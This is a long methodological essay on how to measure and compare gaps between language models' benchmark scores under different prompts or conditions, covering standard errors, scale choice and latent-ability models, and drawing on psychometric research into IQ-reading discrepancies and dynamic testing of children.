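The two scores alone don't determine the standard error. When a score rises from 50% to 60%, anywhere from 10% to 90% of the answers could have changed between right and wrong, so the standard error could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.2 points. Many more answers often change than the gap suggests, at least when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Typically, the share of questions whose result changed was about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy,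 but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

Comparing two models' gaps requires more precision than measuring one. If both have a standard error of 1.95 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.95, or about 2.8 points. The gaps would have to differ by more than 5 points to be distinguishable, so an evaluator couldn't tell the 10-point gain from the 14-point one. (The standard error would be smaller if both models answered the same questions and the prompt tended to help them on the same ones.)

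Whether 500 questions are enough to rank many models depends on how much the true gaps vary between models. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of the gaps is 25/(25 + 3.8), or 0.87. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is only 0.51, and the evaluator would need about 2,000 questions to reach 0.81. Gaps that are reliable across a mixture of tiny and very large models may therefore be unreliable among similar frontier models.

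More runs can also help, up to a point. Suppose 12% of the model's results change when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, whichever of the two prompts is used. Random variation between runs then accounts for 0.12 of the variance of 0.19. Averaging ten runs with each prompt cuts that part to 0.012 and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, because the effect of the prompt varies between questions.

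These figures assume that the questions are independent. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues found that leaving out levels of grouping, such as students within classes, made school districts' gains look more reliable than they were. If a benchmark asks ten questions about each passage of text, ignoring that grouping could likewise make a gap between models look too reliable. Scores can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Singh took one model's answers to the GSM8K mathematics questions and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, which moved its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

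### A precise gap that depends on the format

Li and Ni show how an evaluator can measure a gap precisely without having found a trait. They tested 15 open models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each model answered every question under 16 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. The models did this once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two. Li and Ni took each model's highest-scoring option as its answer, so repeated runs would have given identical results.

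Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt but lost by 16.6 points with two. Llama's accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 67.7%, while Qwen's barely changed. The gap between a model's two scores is therefore 20.4 points larger for Llama than for Qwen, far more than the choice of questions could explain.

However, the examples lowered Llama's accuracy by anywhere from 10 to 51 points, depending on the wording of the instructions. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of in the same message as the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. So the large gap was real, but it reflected how Llama handles one format, not a general inability to learn from examples.

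Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs of models changed places in this way, and 15 of those pairs included Llama. Averaging the results with and without examples would have hidden 15 of the 16 reversals, because the average put one model clearly ahead.

Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, using half of its prompts on one side and half on the other, so any "winner" was false. When they averaged the results with and without examples, they got a false winner in 18.7% of comparisons. Requiring the same winner both with and without examples reduced this to 3.6%. These errors occurred even with eight prompts on each side and thousands of questions, so a comparison between one standard prompt and one better prompt may also be unreliable.

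The number of comparisons also matters, because 15 models form 105 pairs and some will differ by chance. To guard against any false claim on ARC-Easy, Li and Ni required a lead of about 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. By that standard, the gaps in the 500-question example would have to differ by nearly 10 points before an evaluator could safely say which model gained more.

### The Reliable Change Index

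Clinical psychologists use the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991, to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in the patient's score by the standard error of that change, and psychologists count the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the model that gained 10 points on 500 questions, the index is 10/1.95, or 5.1. The index for the model that gained 14 would also be well above 1.96. But their gains differ by only 1.4 standard errors, so two models can both change reliably even when we can't tell which changed more.

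In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) adapted the index to compare successive versions of a model, treating each question as a patient. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times each. The overall score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

Qwen improved reliably on 306 questions and got reliably worse on 254, which left a small overall gain, while 72% of the benchmark showed no reliable change. On most of the unchanged questions, both versions were always right or always wrong. The paper gives conflicting counts of the questions that changed reliably for Llama, 426 and 591, but both counts include many questions that improved and many that got worse. The losses were in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

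Cacioli compared these results for Llama with a single run per version, in which the model always gave its most probable answer. Of the 329 questions that seemed to change between versions in the single runs, 25% had not changed reliably. The single runs also missed 42% of the questions that had changed reliably.

But the index probably classifies too many changes as reliable. It uses one standard error for all the questions in a comparison, and it counts as few as two more correct answers out of ten as reliable improvement. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under both versions, luck alone would produce a change of at least that size, up or down, about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between questions and that other statistical models would handle this better. But luck can't explain most of the changes for Qwen, where the median reliable change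 was nine answers out of ten.

### Why low scorers seem to gain more

As Cronbach and Furby warned, bad luck in the standard run widens a model's gap. Weak models can therefore appear to gain more than strong ones even when a better prompt raises every model's true score by the same amount. In that case, if both scores have the same spread and reliability, and their errors are independent, then

corr(D, L) = −√((1 − rel)/2)

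This gives −0.16 for a reliability of 0.95, −0.32 for 0.80 and −0.71 for zero. The last value, which came up in the debate about stroke recovery, is the one for two unrelated scores.

Models with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average when retested, and the shift is larger for more extreme scores. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the standard run has a reliability of 0.80 and a model scores 20 points below average. Its true score is probably about 16 points below average, so repeating the standard run would raise its score by about 4 points. An evaluator who retested only the weakest models with a new elicitation prompt would wrongly credit those 4 points to the prompt.

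Cacioli saw a similar pattern in his questions. Of the 454 that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none deteriorated. Of the 187 it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this to regression toward the middle, but part of it follows from how he chose the questions. He left out questions that scored 0% under both versions or 100% under both, so a question that started at 0% could stay in the analysis only if it improved.

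Evaluators can remove the effect of run-to-run luck by running the standard test twice. They can use the first result to identify weak models, and subtract the second from the elicited score to get the gap. If every model truly gained 10 points, and run-to-run luck were the only source of error, the correlation between the first result and the gap would then be zero on average.

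## Whether the size of a gap survives a change of scale

Subtracting one score from another assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Percent correct doesn't guarantee this, because the improvement a point represents depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions have almost the same difficulty. A model that improves just enough to answer them gains 40 points, while an equal improvement elsewhere on the scale might add only two or three. If the benchmark's designers replaced half of those 40 questions with much harder ones, the first improvement would add only 20 points.

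### One example in four measures

Suppose a better prompt raises model A from 50% to 60% and model B from 90% to 95%. As before, L is the lower score and H the higher one.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | H − L | 10 | 5 | A |
| Share of headroom | (H − L)/(100 − L) | 20% | 50% | B |
| Error ratio | (100 − H)/(100 − L) | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |
| Log-odds | ln(H/(100 − H)) − ln(L/(100 − L)) | 0.41 | 0.75 | B |

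The error ratio is the share of errors that remain, so a lower number means a larger gain. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5 for A and from 9 to 19 for B.

Three of the four measures favour B, but two of them, the share of headroom and the error ratio, always add up to 1 and so contain the same information. Another simple measure, the ratio of right answers after to right answers before, also favours A, by 1.20 to 1.06. The measures that favour B give conflicting rankings in other cases. A model that goes from 5% to 10% gains 0.75 in log-odds, more than A, but only 5% of its headroom, less than A.

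The best measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the models will do 1,000 separate jobs like the test questions, the prompt adds 100 successes for A and 50 for B, so points are the right measure. But if each job is a chain of ten such steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, A's success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and B's from 35% to 60%.

The choice of scale also affects claim (c), that the gap is a trait that differs between models. In the section on test conditions, three models that started at 30%, 50% and 70% each gained 15 points, so there was no model-by-condition interaction. In log-odds, those gains are 0.65, 0.62 and 0.89, so there is an interaction.

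### Dividing by headroom

Weak models often seem to gain more from help than strong ones. Regression to the mean explains some of this, and strong models' limited headroom may explain more. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, 2026) examined headroom using models that answer questions about images. They trained a small model to write a hint for each question without giving away the answer. For a photograph of three people in a fire engine, the hint was to check whether they wore uniforms or casual clothes. They tested eight models on one benchmark and three of those models on three more, for a total of 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

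Across these combinations, the gain in points correlated at −0.60 with the score without hints. When they divided each gain by the headroom, the correlation was −0.19 and no longer statistically significant. They concluded that strong models gain less because they have fewer errors left, not because hints are worse at correcting those errors. Song and colleagues also divide by the headroom to get their relative gap.

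The two correlations use the same scores, so they show that an apparent link between gap and baseline can depend heavily on the scale. They don't show that the link disappears, because with 17 combinations the 95% interval around −0.19 runs from about −0.6 to 0.3, even if the combinations are treated as independent. In log-odds, the published scores give a correlation of −0.29. A weak correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. The four combinations that started above 85% gained 8% of their headroom on average, while the other 13 gained 24%.

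The hint writer was trained only on how three models responded to its hints. The five models left out of training, which include those four with high baselines, all started at 84% or above. Strong models may therefore have gained less because the hints suited them less. Two models with nearly the same baseline on the same benchmark fit this explanation. GPT-5 Nano, which was used in training, gained 24% of its headroom, while Nova Pro, which wasn't, gained 8%.

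In the 12 combinations with the three training models, the gain in points has almost no correlation with the baseline (−0.05). The gain as a share of headroom has a correlation of 0.61 with the baseline, so dividing by headroom creates a link here instead of removing one.

The correction has another weakness, which follows from a formula in the paper. If R is the share of wrong answers that a hint corrects and W is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

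gain = (100 − L)·R − L·W

share of headroom = R − W·L/(100 − L)

Suppose hints correct 40% of errors and spoil 3% of right answers for each of two models. A model that starts at 60% gains 35.5% of its headroom, but one that starts at 90% gains only 13% of its headroom, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to correct. Dividing by headroom therefore removes the effect of the baseline completely only if the better condition never spoils a right answer. In a real example, hints corrected 38% of Claude 4.5 Opus's errors but spoiled 3% of its right answers, so its score rose by only 0.6 points. Reporting both rates, as Hou and colleagues do, is more informative than reporting the gap, whether raw or divided by headroom.

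Measures that correct for the ceiling also magnify noise near it. One more right answer out of 100 closes 2% of the headroom for a model at 50% and 20% for a model at 95%. In log-odds, a score of 100% is infinite. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's largest gap in points, from 17.5% to 98.0% at low reasoning effort, is 5.4 in log-odds, while the smaller rise from 54.8% to 99.9% at high effort is 6.7. The last part of that rise, from 98.0% to 99.9%, accounts for 3.0 of the 6.7.

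The highest score a model can earn by answering correctly may also be below 100%. If 4% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 96%. Model B, starting at 90%, could then gain only 6 points, so its 5-point gain is 83% of what was possible, rather than the 50% calculated from a ceiling of 100%.

### Real names and invented ones

In the contamination comparisons from the first section, altered tasks might simply have been harder than the originals. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction, replacing people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type.

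Rules kept the logic of each text intact. If an article reported 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented figures also had to add up. Events stayed in the same order, and numbers stayed close enough to the originals to be plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and invented the names, and the researchers checked that the named people and places didn't exist. Human reviewers corrected almost half of the questions and answers. Invented names may still be harder for a model to keep track of, for reasons unrelated to memory.

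All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. Tighidet and colleagues rank them by their accuracy on those texts rather than by the gap. They point out that a small gap can mean either that a model reasons well without familiar facts or that it does badly with or without them. Three of the models illustrate the problem. In this table, the error ratio is the error rate with invented names divided by the error rate with real ones, so a higher ratio means a larger gap.

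| Model | Real names | Invented names | Gap in points | Error ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

Claude ranks first and Llama seventh, although Llama has a much smaller gap. Anyone who chose a model for its small gap would prefer Llama, which makes three times as many mistakes as Claude on the fictitious texts.

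Claude's gap is larger than Llama's by all three measures. It is larger than OLMo's by error ratio and in log-odds, but smaller in points. The choice of measure also matters across all nine models, where the correlation between the gap and accuracy with real names is 0.10 in points, 0.76 by error ratio and 0.74 in log-odds. A researcher could therefore use the same 18 scores to report either that reliance on familiar facts is unrelated to a model's strength or that it increases with strength.

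Changing the scale can't show what causes the gap. If models were just recalling the real answers, their mistakes on the fictitious texts should often match those answers. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of mistakes did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps in some less direct way that they haven't identified.

### Gaps on a latent scale

Another approach is to estimate a model's position on an underlying, or latent, scale of ability and calculate the gap there. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

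score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI explains that the curve is S-shaped because scores can't go below the floor or above the ceiling. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

To find a gap on this scale, an evaluator can solve the equation for C at each score and subtract. If both runs use the same benchmark, the difficulty cancels out:

gap in capability = (log-odds of H − log-odds of L)/α

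On a benchmark with a slope of 1, model A gains 0.41 units and model B gains 0.75. With a slope of 2, each gains half as much.

The scores also need to be adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options per question, chance gives 25%, so the evaluator can first rescale each score as (score − 25)/75. This raises A's gain to 0.56 and B's to 0.77. B is still ahead, but by less, because 50% is only 25 points above chance.

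Comparing a familiar benchmark with an altered one is harder, because each has its own difficulty. If every model does worse on the altered version, the fit will mostly attribute the drop to greater difficulty, leaving only the differences between models. That suits claim (c), but it would hide contamination that had helped every model equally.

Converting a gap into capability units can also mislead. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Taken literally, B's rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 would be worth more than a year of progress. A better prompt for one test is very unlikely to make a model that much better at everything, but the conversion implies that it does, because it describes each model with a single capability number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number is too simple. For example, Claude models do better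 than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Their analysis doesn't use elicitation gaps, because they keep only the highest score when a model has scores from several evaluation settings.

The most serious difficulty is the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. Even 1,324 scores are therefore not enough to determine which is right. On the straight line, a gap in capability is the gap in points divided by the slope, so A gains twice as much as B, but on the S-curve B gains nearly twice as much as A.

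### Whether ability has natural units

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every scale of AI ability. It objects to the index mainly because the assumed curve determines the size of each interval. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would show only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

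An advantage of the stricter Rasch model from psychometrics, in which all benchmarks have the same slope, is that each extra unit of capability multiplies an AI model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. But the essay points out that these are units of success at answering questions, which needn't be proportional to ability. Someone who gets six sums right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Psychologists have had the same trouble when combining tests for different school years into one scale, where older pupils can seem to learn faster or slower than younger ones, depending on the method.

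One can accept all this and still defend some comparisons between gaps. The essay itself allows that people can roughly order intervals without units. For instance, the United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the difference is much smaller than that between the United States and North Korea. Similarly, a gap doesn't need natural units if its sign and its rank among other gaps are the same on every reasonable scale.

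If a model scores higher with a better prompt, it scores higher on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. But which of two gaps is larger can depend on the scale. One gap is larger than another on all such scales only if its range contains the other's. For example, the range from 40% to 70% contains the range from 50% to 60%, so the first gap is at least as large on any of them. If neither range contains the other, some scale will reverse which gap is larger by stretching the part that only one of them covers.

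Few real comparisons meet this condition. The nine models in *MemoReason* form 36 pairs, and only one pair meets it: OLMo-3-7B-Think's range contains Llama's. A less strict test is whether the same gap is larger in points, error ratio and log-odds. This is true of 27 of the 36 pairs, including Claude and Llama, although some of the differences are too small to trust. A scale that stretched the interval between 77% and 78% could still make Llama's gap larger than Claude's, but it would be hard to justify.

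This defence works for Claude and Llama, but it fails for models A and B, because points and log-odds are both reasonable scales and they give different answers about which model gained more. An evaluator who says that A gained more than B has to name the scale and give a reason for choosing it, such as the kind of work the models will do.

The gap is least useful in comparisons that hold on every scale. In these comparisons, one model's range of scores contains the other's, so the model with the larger gap has the lower score in one condition, the higher score in the other, or both. An evaluator can see this from the scores without calculating the gap.

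## What testing on people showed about gaps as a basis for diagnosis

Schools have based decisions about individual children on gaps between test scores since the 1970s. Researchers have studied whether the gap provides any information that the lower score doesn't, most thoroughly in two cases. One is the diagnosis of reading disability from the difference between a child's IQ and reading score. The other is dynamic testing, in which an examiner tests a child without help and then with help, and treats the improvement as a sign of the child's potential.

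### Reading below what IQ predicts

Some children read badly even though they seem bright, see and hear normally, and have had ordinary teaching. Psychologists call this unexpected underachievement. Many suspected it had a different cause from the reading problems of children who find all schoolwork hard.

Michael Rutter and William Yule (1975) expressed this idea statistically, using regression to predict each child's reading from age and IQ. They described children who read far below the prediction as having "specific reading retardation", and reported that these children differed from other poor readers. However, the other poor readers included children with brain injuries and intellectual disabilities, whom later studies generally left out.

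US regulations adopted a looser version of the idea in 1977. To qualify for special education for a learning disability, a child had to show a "severe discrepancy" between intellectual ability and achievement in at least one of seven areas, such as reading comprehension or calculation. Schools also had to rule out other explanations, such as poor eyesight or inadequate teaching. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, explain that the wording was deliberately vague because experts agreed on little about learning disabilities except that the underachievement was unexpected. Each state decided how to measure the discrepancy, and most simply subtracted an achievement score from an IQ score. Both tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. According to *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia*, diagnosis typically requires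 a gap of 15 to 30 points.

Simple subtraction can pick out different children than Rutter and Yule's regression does. Suppose IQ and reading scores correlate at 0.6, so each extra point of IQ raises the expected reading score by 0.6 points.

| Child | IQ | Reading | Gap | Expected reading | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 130 | 112 | 18 | 118 | 6 |
| S | 80 | 70 | 10 | 88 | 18 |

A rule that requires a gap of 15 points identifies R, who reads better than nearly four in five children. It misses S, who reads worse than about 98% of children and well below the level that S's IQ predicts. Cronbach and Furby preferred measures like the shortfall in the last column to raw gains, and the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases also specified a regression-adjusted gap.

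Regression doesn't settle whether the gap matters, though. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?* gives the example of two children who both score 85 in reading, one with an IQ of 110 and the other with an IQ of 99. Under a rule based on the gap, only the first might get help, although both read equally badly. Treating them differently would make sense if the first child had a different kind of reading problem or would gain more from teaching.

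### Poor readers with and without the gap

Researchers tested this by comparing poor readers who had the gap with poor readers who didn't. If the gap provides information that the low reading score doesn't, the two groups should differ in ways that the definition doesn't guarantee.

An early comparison, *The Validity of Discrepancy-Based Definitions of Reading Disabilities* (Fletcher, 1992), used three definitions to group 1,069 children whom schools or parents had referred for evaluation, and its results cast doubt on the gap as a basis for diagnosis. Stanovich and Siegel (1994) compared poor readers with and without a gap on the skills behind reading, such as sounding out made-up words, and found no difference in kind between the two groups. Fletcher and other colleagues (1994) replaced IQ with listening comprehension, on the theory that a child who understands speech well should also understand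 text, and still found no major differences between the groups.

In a meta-analysis of 46 studies, Stuebing and colleagues (2002) compared children with the gap to children without it. On average, the children with the gap scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on behaviour, 0.12 lower on school achievement and 0.30 higher on cognitive ability. A difference of 0.30 means that a typical child with the gap does better than about 62% of the children without it. Even this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the children with the gap have higher IQs by definition, and IQ tests and other cognitive tests measure many of the same things. Beaujean and colleagues add that the two groups overlapped considerably on the abilities most closely related to reading.

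*Evidence-Based Assessment of Learning Disabilities in Children and Adolescents* (Fletcher, Francis and colleagues, 2005) reviewed this work along with research on other outcomes. Studies had not found that the two groups differed in their long-term progress or in how well they responded to teaching. Genetic studies found negligible to small differences, which might just reflect regression to the mean. Of the 32 studies in the meta-analysis with a clearly defined measure of ability, 19 used a full IQ score, 12 used only the verbal or the non-verbal part, and one used listening comprehension. The results were much the same whichever measure was used.

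Even if noisy tests had put a fifth of the children in each group there by mistake, the true differences between the groups in behaviour and achievement would not be large. Defenders of the gap could object that such errors make the groups look more alike than they are, and at that rate a true difference of 0.50 would appear as 0.30. But by the same calculation, the true difference would be only about −0.08 in behaviour and −0.20 in achievement.

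### Children who change groups

A school needs to classify each child correctly, which is harder than finding an average difference between groups. Suppose an IQ test has a reliability of 0.95 and a reading test 0.90. If their errors are independent, the measured gap has a standard error of 15 × √(0.05 + 0.10), or about 5.8 points. A child whose true gap is 20 points would have a measured gap below a 15-point threshold about one time in five.

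Francis and colleagues (2005) studied this problem in real and simulated data. Fletcher and colleagues report that up to 35% of cases changed groups when the researchers applied a cut-off to a single test, and that rules based on two tests had similar problems. Reading scores form a continuous range with no natural break between disabled and other readers, so any threshold separates some children who hardly differ. Retesting would help, but one proposal, to assess each child's gap four times, would take 10 to 12 hours per child.

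Diagnoses are unstable whether they are based on the gap or on a cut-off for reading alone. The case against the gap is instead that adding an IQ test made the classification less reliable without making it more valid. Reading and mathematics scores, by contrast, separated children into groups that differed in cognitive skills, brain activity and the teaching that helped them. But Fletcher and colleagues thought that low achievement alone was not enough for a diagnosis, because poverty or bad teaching can also cause low scores.

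The rule also delayed help, because a child didn't qualify until their achievement had dropped far enough below their IQ. By then, the problems were often hard to treat. Fletcher, Coulter and colleagues called this a "wait to fail" model in *Alternative Approaches to the Definition and Identification of Learning Disabilities*. An evaluation cost several thousand dollars on average and gave teachers little guidance on what to teach. Four expert reports had recommended change, and everyone who wrote the paper had served on at least one of the groups that produced those reports.

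Congress stopped requiring the discrepancy in 2004. The regulations that followed still let states use it, but also let them consider how a child responds to intervention. In that approach, a school gives a struggling child increasingly intensive teaching and monitors progress with frequent short tests. Fletcher and colleagues point out that this still measures a kind of discrepancy, between the child's progress and that of most children. Its advantage is that it relies on many measurements of the skill that matters instead of one measurement each of two different skills. States could also use "other alternative research-based procedures", which the regulations did not define.

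### What defenders of the gap say

Callinan, Cunningham and Theiler (2012), in *Revisiting Discrepancy Theory in Learning Disabilities*, accept that the gap is a poor way to identify individual children, but argue that it represents the concept of a learning disability well. If a learning disability means achieving less than one's other abilities would suggest, a low reading score alone covers only half of the definition. They propose keeping the gap as a baseline for judging better methods. Wagner, Zirps and colleagues similarly describe poor readers as a mixture of people whose reading is in line with their other abilities and people with dyslexia, whose reading is not. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?* questions using the gap to allocate help, but suggests that it may work well for selecting research participants.

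This defence is reasonable, because a child's reading problem can be surprising even if two groups of poor readers respond equally well to teaching. But the defence makes the gap a matter of definition, and parents and schools mostly want to know what will happen to a child and what would help.

*Test of the definition of learning disability* (2005) provides some evidence for using the gap to diagnose learning disability. Critics had worried that this rule would label bright children with good scores as disabled. The study used the gap to diagnose 312 children, 66% of its sample. Only 7% of the children were diagnosed on the basis of an achievement score in the 90s. These children had an average IQ of 123, and their parents and teachers rated them as having learning problems. The study concluded that the rule had not diagnosed too many children, because every child had at least one achievement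 score below 100. That is a weak safeguard, since half of all children score below 100 on any one such test. The ratings are better evidence, although adults may expect more of a child they know to be clever.

### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

Other defenders thought the mistake was relying on a single IQ score. The later regulations allowed schools to consider a "pattern of strengths and weaknesses", and several methods now look for one. *PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System* describes a method that compares tests of mental processes with tests of achievement. The process tests leave out vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic so that they would not overlap in content with the achievement tests.

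The most common method in the United States is called dual discrepancy/consistency. The child must score low in an area of achievement and in at least one related cognitive ability, such as short-term memory for a child who reads badly, and average or better in the other abilities. This in effect replaces one gap with several. It is more plausible than the old rule because it proposes a reason for the low achievement.

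Beaujean and colleagues found little evidence that this method works. In a simulation by Stuebing and colleagues, in which the researchers knew which cases had the pattern, the method missed many of them, and about half of the cases it identified did not have the pattern. When Miciak and colleagues applied it to students who had responded poorly to extra reading lessons, only 17% to 25% met its criteria, depending on the threshold. Some students who respond poorly to such lessons may not have a learning disability, but those who met the criteria also differed little in achievement from those who didn't. In a nationally representative sample of more than 7,000 people, 37% had both an academic and a cognitive weakness, compared with an estimated 10% who have a learning disability, although the full method imposes further conditions.

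Supporters of the method objected that Kranzler and colleagues, in one of the critical studies, had applied the criteria incorrectly and measured each broad ability with a single short test. Kranzler and colleagues repeated their analysis with composite scores and got nearly the same results. In a separate simulation, extra tests improved accuracy only modestly.

Diagnosis based on uneven profiles can also miss severe cases. Skills such as vocabulary, rapid naming and awareness of speech sounds are correlated, so children with the worst reading problems tend to score low on all of them. Fletcher and colleagues point out that these children have flatter profiles, and that a rule that requires unevenness may exclude the children who most need help. This is a kind of floor effect, and it means that the size of the unevenness can't be used to measure severity.

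Beaujean and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses on whether a child's profile of high and low scores predicts how much the child benefits from extra teaching. Both found that improvement was related much more strongly to children's starting achievement than to patterns in their IQ scores.

### Testing a child with help

Dynamic testing comes closer to what AI evaluators do, because the examiner compares a child's performance on one kind of task under two conditions. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In his best-known example, two ten-year-olds working alone solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With some guidance, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development, and he thought it revealed abilities that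 were still developing. This is a version of claim (c), since the two children have the same lower score and the gap is supposed to predict which will learn more.

Examiners use two main procedures. In one, they test the child, teach the skill and test again. In the other, they respond to each mistake with increasingly explicit hints and record how many the child needs.

In one reading test, the examiner teaches a child to read made-up words like "vop", then "vope" and then "vopping". The child must read five out of six new words correctly to reach the next stage, and a child who fails gets a more explicit lesson. *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* reports on whether a test of this kind predicted how 134 first-graders would respond to 14 weeks of tutoring in small groups. The children had all made too little progress in ordinary lessons.

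### Embretson's model

Measuring learning potential by subtraction runs into the problems of scale and error that the previous two sections described. Susan Embretson (1991) proposed a model that avoids some of them by treating the ability to profit from help as a latent variable of its own. In its simplest form, with one test before help and one after,

log-odds of success before help = θ₁ − b

log-odds of success after help = θ₁ + θ₂ − b

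Here b is the difficulty of the question, θ₁ is the person's initial ability and θ₂ is their modifiability, which is how much the help improves their performance. The model adds another θ for each additional round of help.

Suppose two children answer questions with a difficulty of 0, and both have a modifiability of 1. The first has an initial ability of 0 and improves from 50% to 73%. The second has an initial ability of 2 and improves from 88% to 95%. The second child gains 7 points rather than 23 because they had less room to improve, but in the model both children are equally able to benefit from help.

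Researchers can also use the model to test claim (c) by checking whether θ₂ varies between people by more than measurement error. If θ₂ were the same for everyone, the help would just make every question easier by a fixed amount.

In Embretson's model, θ₂ is the difference between a person's ability after help and before it, so the redundancy argument still applies. Bad luck on the first test still makes the estimate of θ₂ too high. The comparison between the two children also depends on measuring ability in log-odds, which is a choice of scale like any other.

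### What testing with help adds

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies of dynamic testing across several school subjects. Dynamic and ordinary tests correlated similarly with later achievement, but the dynamic scores explained some additional variation when researchers used both. Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, reached a similar conclusion from 18 studies that followed children over time. In studies that controlled for several ordinary tests, the dynamic test typically explained about another 5% of the variation in later reading.

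That figure is a median, and the results varied widely. A study of 50 language learners in Iran attributed 33% of the variation in reading comprehension to the dynamic test. A Chilean study of 813 children found only 4% to 5%, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for non-verbal reasoning. One of the most careful studies controlled for vocabulary, IQ, attention and several reading skills, and found that dynamic testing explained an extra 1% of the variation.

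The benefit may also be short-lived. In a Danish study, a dynamic test of speech sounds in kindergarten explained an extra 7% of the variation in word reading at the end of that year, 3% the following November, and no significant amount by the end of first grade.

Floor effects could account for some of the advantage. Many children who are just starting school score near zero on ordinary reading tests, and a test with teaching or hints spreads their scores out. This is a good reason to use such a test, but an easier ordinary test might have some of the same benefit. Dixon and colleagues did not find widespread floor effects in their 18 studies, although many of the studies didn't report enough detail to tell.

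These results show that a second test with help can be worthwhile, but they don't show that its predictive value comes from the gain. Twelve of the 18 studies used graded hints, where the score reflects how much help a child needed rather than the difference between two test scores. In some of the others, children learned a script that was new to them, such as Hebrew letters or strings of dots and dashes. Almost everyone would score zero before the lesson, so the gain would be practically the same as the score after teaching.

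Even when the gap and the aided score differ, the usual analysis can't separate them. The section on redundancy showed that either one adds the same amount to a linear prediction that already uses the unaided score. (This may not hold exactly in practice, because many studies control for a different test from the one they repeat with help.) So if a dynamic score explains an extra 5% of the variance, that supports giving the second test, but it isn't evidence for Vygotsky's interpretation of the gap.

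One study in the review did report the two parts separately. Gruhn and colleagues (2020) gave 275 Dutch children a computerised reading test that offered one hint after a wrong answer, and took the score on second attempts as a measure of the potential to learn from feedback. Only the first-attempt scores predicted growth in reading comprehension. Dixon and colleagues suggest that one hint and a short follow-up may not have been enough to reveal an effect. They may be right, but the study still provides no evidence that the gain predicts growth.

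A person's score can also rise for reasons other than the help. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* found no difference between psychiatric patients who received training between two tests, patients who only practised, and a control group. With only 11 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of training. The researchers attribute the result to large differences in how individuals progressed and remain hopeful about the method. But without a comparison group, an examiner can't tell how much of a person's gain comes from taking the test twice.

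*When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* describes it as an open question whether knowing how much support a student needs improves predictions of grades or graduation. It is also unclear whether this knowledge helps teachers choose better lessons.

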